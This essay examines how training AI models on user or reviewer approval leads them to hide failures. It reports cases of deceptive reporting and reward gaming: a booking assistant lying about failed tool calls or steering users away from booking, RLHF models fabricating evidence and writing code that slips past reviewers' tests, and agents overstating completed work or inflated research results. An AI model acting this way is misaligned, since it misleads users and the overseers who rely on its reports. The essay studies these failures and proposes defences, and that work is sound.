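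In therapy-talk, the filter flagged most of the harmful replies, but the model learned to write them anyway. Among the replies that passed, mildly encouraging ones got better ratings than neutral ones. Training on this difference made the model increasingly encouraging, well beyond anything left in its training data. By the end, the filter was rejecting almost every conversation. Removing the worst examples is therefore not enough if the remaining ones all push the model in the same direction. A developer could at least have noticed the problem from the rising rejection rate.

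The filter failed differently in the booking environment. Its instructions said that users could not see the tool calls and gave hiding an error as an example of deception. The filter stopped the assistant from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. In Carroll's example, a user wants tickets for an international film festival, and the assistant replies that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggests starting with a shorter film. In the Bali conversation, the filtered model's notes no longer mentioned the error. The model planned to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys.

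Being talked out of a film festival harms most people less than arriving without a ticket, but it is a silent failure. Unlike someone who arrives without a ticket, a user who changed her mind has no reason to complain, and the telemetry shows a pleasant conversation. Carroll compares filtering out such behavior to whack-a-mole, because the ratings still reward hiding the failure after a filter blocks one way of doing it.

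A narrower check might have worked better than a judgment about harm. The company's logs contain the tool's error, so a checking model would only need to decide whether the next reply mentions it. Williams and colleagues evaluated their models this way. False claims, discouragement and needless requests for details would all fail this check because they leave the error out.

### Why standard tests missed the change

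The researchers ran their trained models through two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. One sycophancy test adds a user's opinion to quiz questions and measures how much the model's accuracy changes. The other asks for feedback on a poem, an argument or a math solution and checks how the feedback changes when the user claims to like or dislike the work. The toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences and scores how offensive the results are.

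None of these tests includes a failed tool call or notes about a gullible user. The booking model scored about the same as before training, and so did the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users. The model that gave riskier advice became less sycophantic by these measures. Adding safety data improved the therapy model's scores but left most of its harmful behavior in place, so the better scores would have misled a company that relied on them.

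However, the behavior also appeared outside the exact situations in training. For example, the model trained on action-advice also lied consistently about bookings, so tests closer to the model's actual use could have found the problem. When a reader of the post proposed running the tests with gullible users, one of the researchers expected much worse scores. Another model that read conversations like those in training also detected open encouragement of harm, but it often missed the subtler steering.

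### Was the feedback built to be exploited?

The researchers arguably built much of this result into the simulation. The booking tool never works. They told the rating model, "The user doesn't like errors," and told the assistant that users will not know about an error unless it mentions one. Real customers may dislike errors too, but many would be grateful to learn that a booking had failed before they travel.

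Other details weaken the objection. The assistant's instructions also forbade it to give ticket information that did not come from a successful tool call, so a false confirmation broke them. Before training, the model had the same instructions and rarely lied. The instructions may have made deception easier for the model to find, but training on the ratings made it common.

Williams and colleagues concede that a tool that always fails is unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it does. They add that only a small minority of users need to give exploitable feedback, and that people do so for ordinary reasons, such as liking agreement or judging too early. They also cite a concurrent study in which training led a model to mislead human reviewers.

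The reply is convincing but incomplete. The researchers tested the 2% result only in therapy-talk, so it does not directly support the booking case, but this matters little because no user there can see the tool's output. A more realistic failure rate might not weaken the effect much. Suppose the tool fails 5% of the time, the assistant always admits it, and those users give the lowest ratings. Honest reports would then make up 80% of the worst-rated sixteenth, and training would discourage them. The experiment cannot show how much delayed complaints, refunds and visible booking confirmations would reduce the effect in a real product.

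### Hidden failures in stronger models

The models in this experiment are far weaker than the agents people use in 2026. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later trained two newer models of about the same size, without tools, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Harmful content, such as false claims about a product, became more common in nine of ten comparisons.

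El and Zou also tested one of the sales models on people, who preferred its pitches to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons, so a skill learned from simulated users can carry over to real ones. The trained model misrepresented the product in 2.6% of its pitches, up from 2.3% before training. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won its comparison, those pitches would explain less than 0.2 of the 6 percentage points by which the model beat an even split. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than the misrepresentation El and Zou measured.

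Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reports failures, without training it on user feedback. They asked it for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made every tool call fail. When the tool flagged an error, the model never answered dishonestly under their main instructions. When the tool reported "ok" but returned a redacted value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest, though this count includes answers that merely repeated the unusable text as if it were the value. Adding one sentence that required the model to state first whether the retrieval had succeeded cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%.

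The booking tool did flag its errors, and Llama stopped reporting them only after training. A model can therefore overstate its success either because it does not recognize a failure or because training has penalized it for reporting one. A required status line helps with unrecognized failures, but it may stop working if training penalizes honest reports, which Sethi and colleagues did not test. It may also work less well on more open-ended tasks. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* that agents built on 11 popular models guessed results and fabricated files when they ran into obstacles, and that changing the instructions helped only a little.

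Newer agents still hide failures. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of agents under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota while cleaning out a Gmail account and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the additions a user had requested on Spotify but abandoned the removals after receiving a notice that its future eligibility was at risk. It marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions. A user who checked the additions would find them all in place and might well accept the work.

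Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who led the booking experiment, have since helped OpenAI measure such behavior in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that lying about tools rose from 65 per 100,000 ChatGPT replies with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4, or about one reply in 480. Misrepresenting completed work stayed at about one reply in 390. These figures cover ChatGPT's reasoning models but not OpenAI's coding agent, and do not show whether training on user feedback contributed.

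To address the weakness of the standard tests, OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the failures. For GPT-5.4, this method predicted 198 lies about tools per 100,000 replies, close to the actual rate of 207. It did much worse on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 and an actual rate of 35.2, and attributes the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

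## Models trained to satisfy time-limited reviewers

The users in the booking experiment never saw the output that would have exposed the assistant's lies. Most people who judge an agent's work can see all of it but have too little time to check it. A developer who reviews a program for ten minutes will probably approve it if she finds no error in that time. Training on her approval teaches a model to avoid the errors she can find in ten minutes but does not penalize the others.

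Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, g the share of correct outputs that reviewers approve, and m the share of wrong outputs that they approve by mistake. The approval rate is

cg + (1 − c)m.

Training can raise c, which makes the work better; g, which makes good work easier to recognize; or m, which makes bad work harder to recognize. Because m is weighted by 1 − c, raising it has the largest effect on hard tasks, where most attempts fail.

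Research on sycophancy gave an early sign of this problem. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive replies that agreed with them against replies that explained the mistake. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. For the hardest ones, the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage, so training on approval cannot be the only cause.

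### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training a model to satisfy time-limited reviewers makes people worse at judging its work. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In the first task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and would take about 15 minutes to read, so a reviewer could read about a fifth of the passage or search it for the evidence the model cited.

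In the second task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Reviewers had ten minutes to judge the program and could run it on their own test cases.

The reviewers had relevant experience and an incentive to be careful. For the passages, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. The researchers trained the reviewers, dismissed those who did badly, paid more for correct judgments and did not tell them which model had produced each output.

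The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters. For the passages, they tried one reward model trained on judgments of arguments about such passages and another trained on visitors' general preferences on LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how reviewers tested programs. In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with reviewers' judgments at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between reviewers.

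| | Passages, specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| True accuracy | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |
| Reviewers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. In the first column, reviewers ended up doing worse than chance, even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

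### What the reviewers missed

Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests. One program passed four of a reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests for that problem. If the reviewer's tests had been a random sample of the benchmark's, the program's chance of passing all four would have been 0.268⁴, or about 0.5%. Its errors were concentrated in cases the reviewer did not think to try.

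The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so reviewers relied on tests instead of following the logic. Reviewers often looked first for code that might fail in unusual cases, such as reading past the end of a list. The trained model wrote less such code. That would improve a correct program, but in a wrong one it removed the clue reviewers looked for first.

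In the passage task, the model invented evidence before and after training. The original model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and one of its arguments switched from defending the first answer to defending the second. The trained model argued consistently. To support a wrong answer about the funding of open-access journals, it fabricated quotations full of economic statistics, and the reviewer wrote that the statistics indicated the answer was correct.

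### A dispute over the experiment

Researchers have often cited this experiment as evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that reading in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and Carroll also co-led the booking experiment, but they object to the training setup used here.

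Chandna and colleagues found that the code for the passage task cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model had little chance to learn the right answer. The reward models received no passage at all, so they had no way to identify the right answer. When the critics repeated the experiment, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

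They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training with the general reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When the new model got the old, shortened passages, its accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full text therefore explains most of the gain, but the other changes also mattered.

Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They said that many developers shorten inputs to save computing power. They also said they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. This is a reasonable defense of using a poorly informed reward model, but it does not justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer.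 A model that cannot find the answer can raise its reward only by arguing better. The passage result is therefore best read as evidence about tasks that a model cannot do, like the booking task in which the tool always failed.

The critics did not repeat the study with human reviewers, so they cannot tell whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. Suppose those answers had become more convincing by as much as in the original study. At 49% accuracy, with reviewers accepting 46.7% of wrong answers, about 24% of all answers are wrong and accepted. At 72% accuracy, with reviewers accepting 70.2% of wrong answers, about 20% of all answers are wrong and accepted. Users would encounter fewer undetected errors, even though reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors.

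The programming result is harder to dismiss. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if flaws in the training code explained most of the effect, although the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs' length, which may have encouraged dense code. They also measured the starting model's accuracy at about 35%. At that accuracy, by the formula above, a rise of 18.3 points in m raises approval by 0.65 × 18.3, or about 12 points, which is most of the 14.3 points that Wen and colleagues observed.

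In the original paper, Wen and colleagues also trained other copies of the models on true correctness, measured by the answer key or the full set of tests. Accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted rose much less than under the approval-like rewards. If these runs used the same shortened inputs, the reward must have contributed to the difference, because the inputs alone cannot explain it.

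### Overstated success in current agents

The models in that study are now several generations old. More recent evidence comes from system cards, the reports companies publish on their tests of a new model. Most of it shows how often models overstate success, but not why.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, will misrepresent completed work in ChatGPT about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. The forecast is based on replaying real conversations, as described in the previous section. Coding agents on OpenAI's own projects gave more cause for concern. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. After a user challenged this, the model found that its script assigned the expected result instead of computing it.

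OpenAI also observed the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results, though rarely. It classifies most misbehavior by its coding agents, such as overstating confidence or success, as low in severity. That is fair for a single case, but when users believe small exaggerations, failures go unnoticed. A company that trains on whether users accept the output should therefore worry especially about these exaggerations.

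In September 2026, OpenAI published results from two tests in the system card for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. One test counts misleading final reports on coding tasks, including false claims that the agent had completed or checked something. The other gives the model a task that needs web search when the search tool is unavailable, and counts replies that don't mention that the tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed to mention the missing search tool ten times as often.

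These ratios show a large improvement between two models, but they are weak evidence of how often users encounter the problem. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standing instructions that its products use to discourage it. The best available estimate for ordinary use is still the earlier figure of about one ChatGPT reply in 390, which covers older models and excludes coding agents.

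The improvement may also have partly reversed. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (2026), on the website Pickuma, relays a report by The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra concealed failed coding work twice as often as a comparison model in tests by OpenAI. The article does not identify the comparison model. If it was GPT-6 Astra and the test was the same, GPT-6.2 Astra would still misreport its work half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

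An independent evaluation from October 2026 shows the same fault in research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable's achieved none.

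Both models nevertheless reported inflated gains. They had repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score more likely by chance. Even if a method has no effect, the best of ten such runs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and only for some measurements. Sol omitted them from its write-up. Both also described their methods at length as new, although the methods had little effect and drew on existing work that the write-ups barely acknowledged.

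Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, were not fully open about their solutions either. GPT-6 Astra based its solution on part of that method but did not disclose this. Claude Fable 5.1 described one change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score. The researchers had to check every result themselves, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the work.

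Owen and Bye leave open whether the two original models were cheating, confused or incoherent. The experiment also can't show whether training on approval taught the models to inflate results, because Epoch AI tested finished models and did not vary their training.

### Other ways a model could learn to overstate

Flawed automatic graders could produce the same behavior without any human approval. Developers often train models on tasks whose answers a program can check. Wang and colleagues point out that a check on the final answer gives the same reward to sound reasoning and to a lucky guess with an invented explanation. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that models may have learned during training to exploit such loopholes. For example, a program that only compared the result with the expected value would have passed GPT-5.6 Sol's script.

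The programming half of Wen and colleagues' study is also a case of a flawed automatic grader, since the reward came from two easy tests. The trained model's programs misled people because people checked them in much the same way as the tests did. Human approval and automatic grading are therefore not entirely separate explanations. Both reward errors that a shallow check misses, and training a model against one such check can make it better at passing another.

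Models may also overstate success because they imitate people. Before training on approval, Wen and colleagues' model had learned only to copy existing answers and arguments, yet it already fabricated evidence, and reviewers accepted more than 40% of its wrong answers. Training on approval made the fabrications more convincing. Imitation could also explain some of Epoch AI's findings, since scientists don't always report every failed run. It explains the omissions better than the repeated runs, because the transcripts show that both models recognized the repeats would falsely inflate their scores.

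OpenAI suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves in coding partly also because it persists longer than GPT-5.5 when it uses the most reasoning. An agent that keeps trying to finish an impossible task has more opportunities to settle for the appearance of success.

To separate these causes, researchers need to compare copies of the same model trained with different rewards, or the same model before and after training on approval. Wen and colleagues and the booking assistant researchers both did this and found that the reward made a difference. Comparisons between commercial models are much less informative, because successive models differ in data, size and training methods as well as rewards.

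### Better checks and rewards for admitting failure

The simplest remedy is to give reviewers more time. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so they could not measure how much this would help. More time should help most with the passages, which reviewers could not finish reading. For programs, running more of the same simple tests might add little, but four tests drawn at random from the benchmark would have caught the program described above more than 99% of the time.

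Another option is to ask several reviewers and follow the majority, which helps only if each reviewer is right more often than not. If five reviewers judged each answer independently and all answers were equally difficult, voting would lower the original error rate of 42.9% to about 37%. But it would raise the post-training rate of 58.5% to about 66%, so voting makes judgments worse once a model has learned to mislead the typical reviewer.

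Automatic assistance has had mixed results. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, such a probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. A second model that reads an agent's written reasoning can help, but OpenAI found that a monitor that read only the reasoning missed some cases. When tools failed or a coding task was impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it would disclose the problem, then presented unverified work as finished. To catch these cases, the monitor needs to compare the reasoning with the final report.

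Changing the reward has worked better in the available experiments. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had a model write 4,096 replies to each misconception and selected the one their reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. Selecting with a perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%. Adding a short dialogue in which the user asks for truthful answers also improved the reward model's choices. This change is easy to make, but it can help only where the reward model can distinguish true replies from false ones.

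Developers can also reward an agent for admitting failure. Suppose approval earns 1, rejection earns 0 and an honest report of failure earns h. By the same comparison as for the booking assistant, admitting failure earns more on average only if h is greater than m. In the programming task, m rose from about 0.30 to 0.48. Setting h at 0.4 would have been enough at the start, but not if m had still risen to 0.48.

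Setting h very high creates a different problem. Let p be the agent's chance of success and e the cost of trying. An honest agent whose correct work always wins approval earns p + (1 − p)h − e if it tries, and h if it reports failure immediately. It therefore tries only when

p > e/(1 − h).

If attempting a task subtracts 0.1 from an agent's reward, an agent that receives 0.4 for admitting failure will attempt any task with more than about a 17% chance of success. If it receives 0.8, it will give up on every task with less than a 50% chance. Better checks avoid this trade-off because they lower m, so a modest reward for honesty is enough.

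## Customer-service agents scored on conversations that end

Customer-service chatbots often get no explicit feedback, because most people leave once they have an answer, and people who have given up leave too. Some vendors count both kinds of conversation as successes and charge for both.

The best-documented case is Fin, a support agent from the software company Intercom, which has since renamed itself Fin. Businesses use the agent to answer their customers' questions and pay for each conversation it resolves, so Intercom earns more when the resolution rate, the share of conversations that count as resolved, rises. The company also uses resolutions to train Fin and to choose which versions to release.

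### What Intercom charges for

Fin's current pricing page lists a $49 monthly base plan that includes 50 resolutions and charges $0.99 for each further outcome. In a confirmed resolution, the customer indicates that Fin's last answer helped, for example by typing "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after that answer without asking for more help. Intercom assumes a resolution after 24 hours of silence.

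| What happens | Does Intercom charge? |
|---|---|
| The customer says the answer helped | Yes |
| The customer is silent for 24 hours after an answer | Yes |
| The answer frustrates the customer, who just leaves | Yes |
| Staff join after an answer, but the customer has not asked for more help | Yes |
| The customer asks for a person, or Fin detects frustration and hands over | No |
| Fin only replies to a greeting | No |
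| Fin asks a clarifying question and gets no reply | No |
| The customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | No, Intercom deducts the charge |

Intercom openly says that a conversation is billable when a frustrated customer just leaves, and it advises businesses to set rules that pass such customers to staff sooner. Its terms have also become stricter. Under an older version of the terms, described on an Intercom help page, a conversation still counted as resolved if the customer asked a follow-up question and an employee answered it before Fin could. A follow-up question now counts as a request for more help.

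The rule about clarifying questions is fair to the business, since a question that goes unanswered doesn't help anyone. But when a customer is about to leave, the rule makes guessing more profitable than asking, because Intercom earns 99 cents if she leaves after a guess and nothing if she leaves after a question. Cursor's reward had the opposite effect on Composer, which learned to ask too many questions. Pedro Tabacof, a scientist at Intercom, says on the podcast The Experimentation Edge that how often Fin asks questions greatly affects some metrics. His team therefore checks that rate when a new version does worse than expected.

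### Containment in telephone menus

Call centers had the same problem long before language models. Their usual measure for an automated telephone menu is the containment rate, the share of calls that the system does not transfer to a person. *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021), an audit by the US Postal Service's Office of Inspector General, examined the agency's customer line, which received more than 90 million calls in fiscal year 2020. The line's containment rate rose from 62% in 2018 to 78% in the first eight months of fiscal year 2021, close to the target of 80%.

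The Postal Service counted callers who hung up in the menus as contained, whether or not they had found what they wanted. The auditors concluded that this overstated the containment rate, but the records did not show by how much, because they showed only whether a caller had stayed for the recorded thank-you message at the end. Most contained callers had hung up before the message, including both people who had heard their delivery date and people who were tired of the menus.

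Containment was highest, at 93%, for "general inquiries", which made up nearly half of all calls. The system put every call in this category until the caller's menu choices moved it to another one, so someone who hung up at the main menu presumably stayed in the category and raised its containment rate. The satisfaction survey missed these callers because it went only to people who had completed the menus. Even among those who answered, about a quarter were very dissatisfied.

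Some of the rise in containment was probably real. The Postal Service had worked on its package-tracking menus, and containment for those calls rose from 48% to 72%. But the auditors considered a high transfer rate a good sign for calls that needed a specialist, and a single target of 80% gives managers a reason to reduce those transfers too. The auditors recommended separate measures for completed and abandoned calls.

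### When staff are harder to reach

Counting abandoned conversations as resolved inflates a support agent's resolution rate. Suppose 1,000 people write to an agent and 600 do not reply after its answer. Of those 600, 450 have had their problem solved and 150 have given up. The other 400 ask for a person, and staff solve 360 of their problems. The reported resolution rate is 60%, but the agent solved only 45% of the problems. Staff solved another 36%, so 81% of customers got help.

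The business then hides the option to talk to a person behind two more menus, and 100 of the 400 customers who wanted it give up.

| | Easy handoff | Hard handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who do not reply | 600 | 700 |
| Reported resolution rate | 60% | 70% |
| Problems the agent solved | 450 | 450 |
| Problems staff solved | 360 | 270 |
| True resolution rate, agent and staff together | 81% | 72% |

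The agent's answers are the same in both columns. Each additional person who gives up adds one reported resolution and reduces the number of solved problems by 0.9 on average. The share of reported resolutions that are false rises from 25% to about 36%.

At Fin's list price, the vendor would earn $99 more. The business would pay that but save the cost of 100 conversations with staff, which is probably much higher. In the short run, then, neither the vendor nor the business loses by the change, but customers do, and they are not party to the contract. Fin's default settings work against this by handing the conversation to staff when a customer asks for a person or shows frustration.

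### Zendesk's check on silence

Zendesk, a competitor, no longer charges for a conversation just because the customer stopped replying. Under terms introduced on May 18, 2026, it waits 72 hours after the customer's last message, and then a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. If so, the conversation is a "verified resolution"; otherwise it is a "contained resolution", which does not use up any of the business's allowance.

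An earlier Zendesk definition also used an AI check, but only to confirm that the response was relevant, and a relevant response can still leave the problem unsolved. In a thread on Zendesk's forum, *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, one business objected in 2024 that the customer had simply left the bot in about 60% of its automated resolutions. Many of those customers may have had their answer, but the business had no way to tell.

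Suppose the new check passes 95% of the solved conversations in the example above and 30% of the abandoned ones. The reported rate is then about 47% with the easy handoff and 50% with the hard one. Making staff harder to reach still raises the rate, but by only 3 percentage points instead of 10.

The check is based only on the conversation. If an agent writes that a refund is on its way and no refund follows, the conversation still looks like a success, as it did when the booking assistant hid its failed bookings. Zendesk also runs the check that determines its own revenue, so its clients have good reason to examine a sample themselves.

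### The case for charging by outcome

Vendors argue that the alternatives are worse. Zendesk points out that if a company counts replies or conversations, a bot that handles thousands of them a day without solving anything is "scaling false success quickly". A price per message would reward an agent for taking ten messages to answer a question that needs two. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) argues that a business should pay only when the agent solves the problem, which ties the vendor's revenue to the agent's performance.

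This is a good argument about failures that customers report. In the example, the vendor earns nothing from the 400 customers who ask for a human, so it has a strong reason to build an agent that can solve their problems. The argument is weaker for silent failures, because the vendor earns as much from them as from successes.

The incentive has worked, by the company's own figures. Fin's resolution rate rose from 23% at launch to an average of 67% by March 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*. Customers giving up is unlikely to explain most of that rise, because many of them would have contacted the business again and its staff would have noticed. But nobody outside the company has published a count of how many resolutions are real.

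In March 2026 Intercom also began to charge for some handoffs. A business can configure Fin to collect information, take certain steps and then pass the case to staff, and Intercom now charges the same 99 cents when Fin completes this procedure. Intercom so has less reason to keep these customers away from staff, but the business pays for conversations that its own employees still have to finish.

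### Training on predicted resolutions

Intercom trains Fin on resolutions. Fergal Reid, its chief AI officer, says on the podcast Chain of Thought that the company built a reward model for whether an answer has resolved a customer's question, and combines it with rewards for things like length and formatting. Unlike Cursor, Intercom does not continuously update the language models trained this way from live reactions. Reid says that customers' needs change from month to month but not from day to day. User feedback more directly affects the retrieval model, which finds help articles for Fin and learns to favor those that resolved similar questions before.

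Reid puts confirmed resolutions at about 30 to 40% of the rate of silent ones, so most of Fin's resolutions are probably silent. Intercom compares both kinds in an A/B test before each release to avoid building what he calls "a deflection machine", one that merely gets rid of people. Silent resolutions should rise, confirmed ones must not fall, and the ratio between them should stay roughly constant.

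The ratio of silent to confirmed resolutions matters most. Suppose the old version produces 300 silent and 100 confirmed resolutions, and the new one drives away 30 more people, who are counted as silent resolutions, without helping anyone else. Confirmed resolutions have not fallen, so the new version passes that part of the test, but the ratio has risen from 3.0 to 3.3, which should alert the team. The test doesn't work when a change makes customers more likely both to leave and to say thank you, and Intercom has found two changes that did something like this.

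### Slower replies and promised refunds

In late 2024, Intercom deliberately delayed Fin's replies by 5 to 20 seconds in a tenth of conversations. The company expected more people to leave and fewer to be satisfied. *Slower Feels Smarter* (Tabacof, 2025) reports that the resolution rate instead rose by up to 2 percentage points, even though the answers were no better. Most of the increase came from assumed resolutions, but confirmed ones also seemed to rise, by 0.4 points. Satisfaction scores did not clearly change. Two further experiments gave similar results.

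Tabacof's best explanation is that people take a delay as a sign of effort. An independent study by Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov of New York University supports this. Washington Square News (2026) reports that the study's 240 participants rated slower chatbot replies as more useful and intelligent, even when the text was identical.

Fin Apex 1.0, a model Intercom trained partly on resolution outcomes, beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 by the same two points in the company's figures (73.1% compared with 71.1%). A delay can't explain that lead, because Apex was the fastest of the models compared. But a gain of this size does not by itself show that the answers are better. When Intercom tests a faster version, it now adds a third group that gets the new version at the old speed.

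Keeping the delay would have brought Intercom about $40,000 a week at list price, given a resolution rate 2 percentage points higher and the over two million conversations a week that Fin handled by March 2026. The company instead cut the median wait for the start of a reply to 7 seconds, 60% below its peak. Commercial pressure happened to favor the customer in this case. Tabacof writes that businesses would rather give their users the best experience than have a slightly higher resolution rate, and he adds on the podcast that a slow agent looks bad in a sales demonstration.

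The second change gave Fin more of the conversation history when it wrote an answer. Positive feedback rose sharply, but so did false statements, including unfounded promises to process refunds. A customer who has just been promised a refund will probably say the answer helped. Her conversation then counts as a confirmed resolution, so the comparison of silent and confirmed resolutions would not expose the problem.

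Intercom caught the increase in false statements because it also has language models check Fin's answers for them. The company held the change back, rewrote Fin's instructions to prevent the new errors and ran the test again. False statements returned to their earlier level. By Tabacof's rough estimate, half of the gain in positive feedback remained, so the extra history had helped customers only about half as much as their feedback first suggested.

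Intercom reports on Fin's product page that its next model, Apex 2.0, has 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and makes 16.5% fewer false statements than Apex 1.0. These figures are more informative than the overall resolution rate, which a vendor can raise just by driving people away.

### Repeat contacts and customers who cannot get out

A customer who comes back with the same problem provides better evidence of whether it was resolved than one who stays silent. Intercom's refund rule uses this evidence only when the customer returns to the same conversation. If she gives up on the chat and phones the next day, the chat still counts as resolved unless the business matches the two contacts, for instance by order number. A forum post from August 2026, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, asks whether any business tracks such returns.

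Businesses that read their own conversations have found false resolutions. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, another post on Intercom's forum, describes one business's review of 40 conversations from four weeks. Intercom had marked 16 (40%) as resolved, but Fin had not solved 9 of those, so the true rate was 17.5%. (The post gives 12.5%, apparently by mistake.) With only 16 cases, the long-run share of false resolutions at this business could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Businesses with a complaint are also more likely to post, so the result is weak evidence about Fin's clients in general.

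In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, warned in *Chatbots in consumer finance* that banks have strong financial incentives to replace human support, and that chatbots that block access to people can lead to violations of the law. The bureau described a "doom loop" in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful text "without an offramp to a human customer service representative", as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *New CFPB report highlights concerns with growing use of chatbots* (2023). One customer had to pay late fees after getting stuck in such a loop, according to Compliance Week. The bureau also found that older people and those whose first language is not English may be unable to reach a person, according to PBS's *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog*.

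These findings rest largely on complaints, so they show that chatbots trap people but not how often. Some of the criticism was about older, rule-based chatbots. Even so, a containment rate would count many of these customers as successes once they closed the chat window.

A company can reach a high resolution rate without hiding the option to talk to a person. *How Pupil Progress went from 55% to 75% Fin Resolution Rate* (Conor, 2025) describes a business that raised its rate by about 20 percentage points in two months while keeping that option clear. The business had also rewritten its help pages and put Fin at the front of its support process, so some of the rise may come from Fin getting easier questions.

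*FinRAG-12B* describes a banking support model trained to reply "I don't know" when its sources contained no answer. It did so 12% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the model it was built from. More than 40 financial institutions use the resulting system, which raised the share of queries resolved by 7.1 percentage points. This share rose even though the model said "I don't know" more often, but the developers also made many other changes, so those replies may not have caused the gain.

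## Merged pull requests as a score for coding agents

A coding agent that works unattended usually counts as successful only if someone uses its work, whereas a customer service conversation can count as a success because the customer left. The agent submits a pull request, which proposes a change to a shared program and shows which lines it would add and delete. Automatic tests often run on the proposal, and the maintainers responsible for the code can comment or ask for changes. Someone then merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the program, or closes it without merging.

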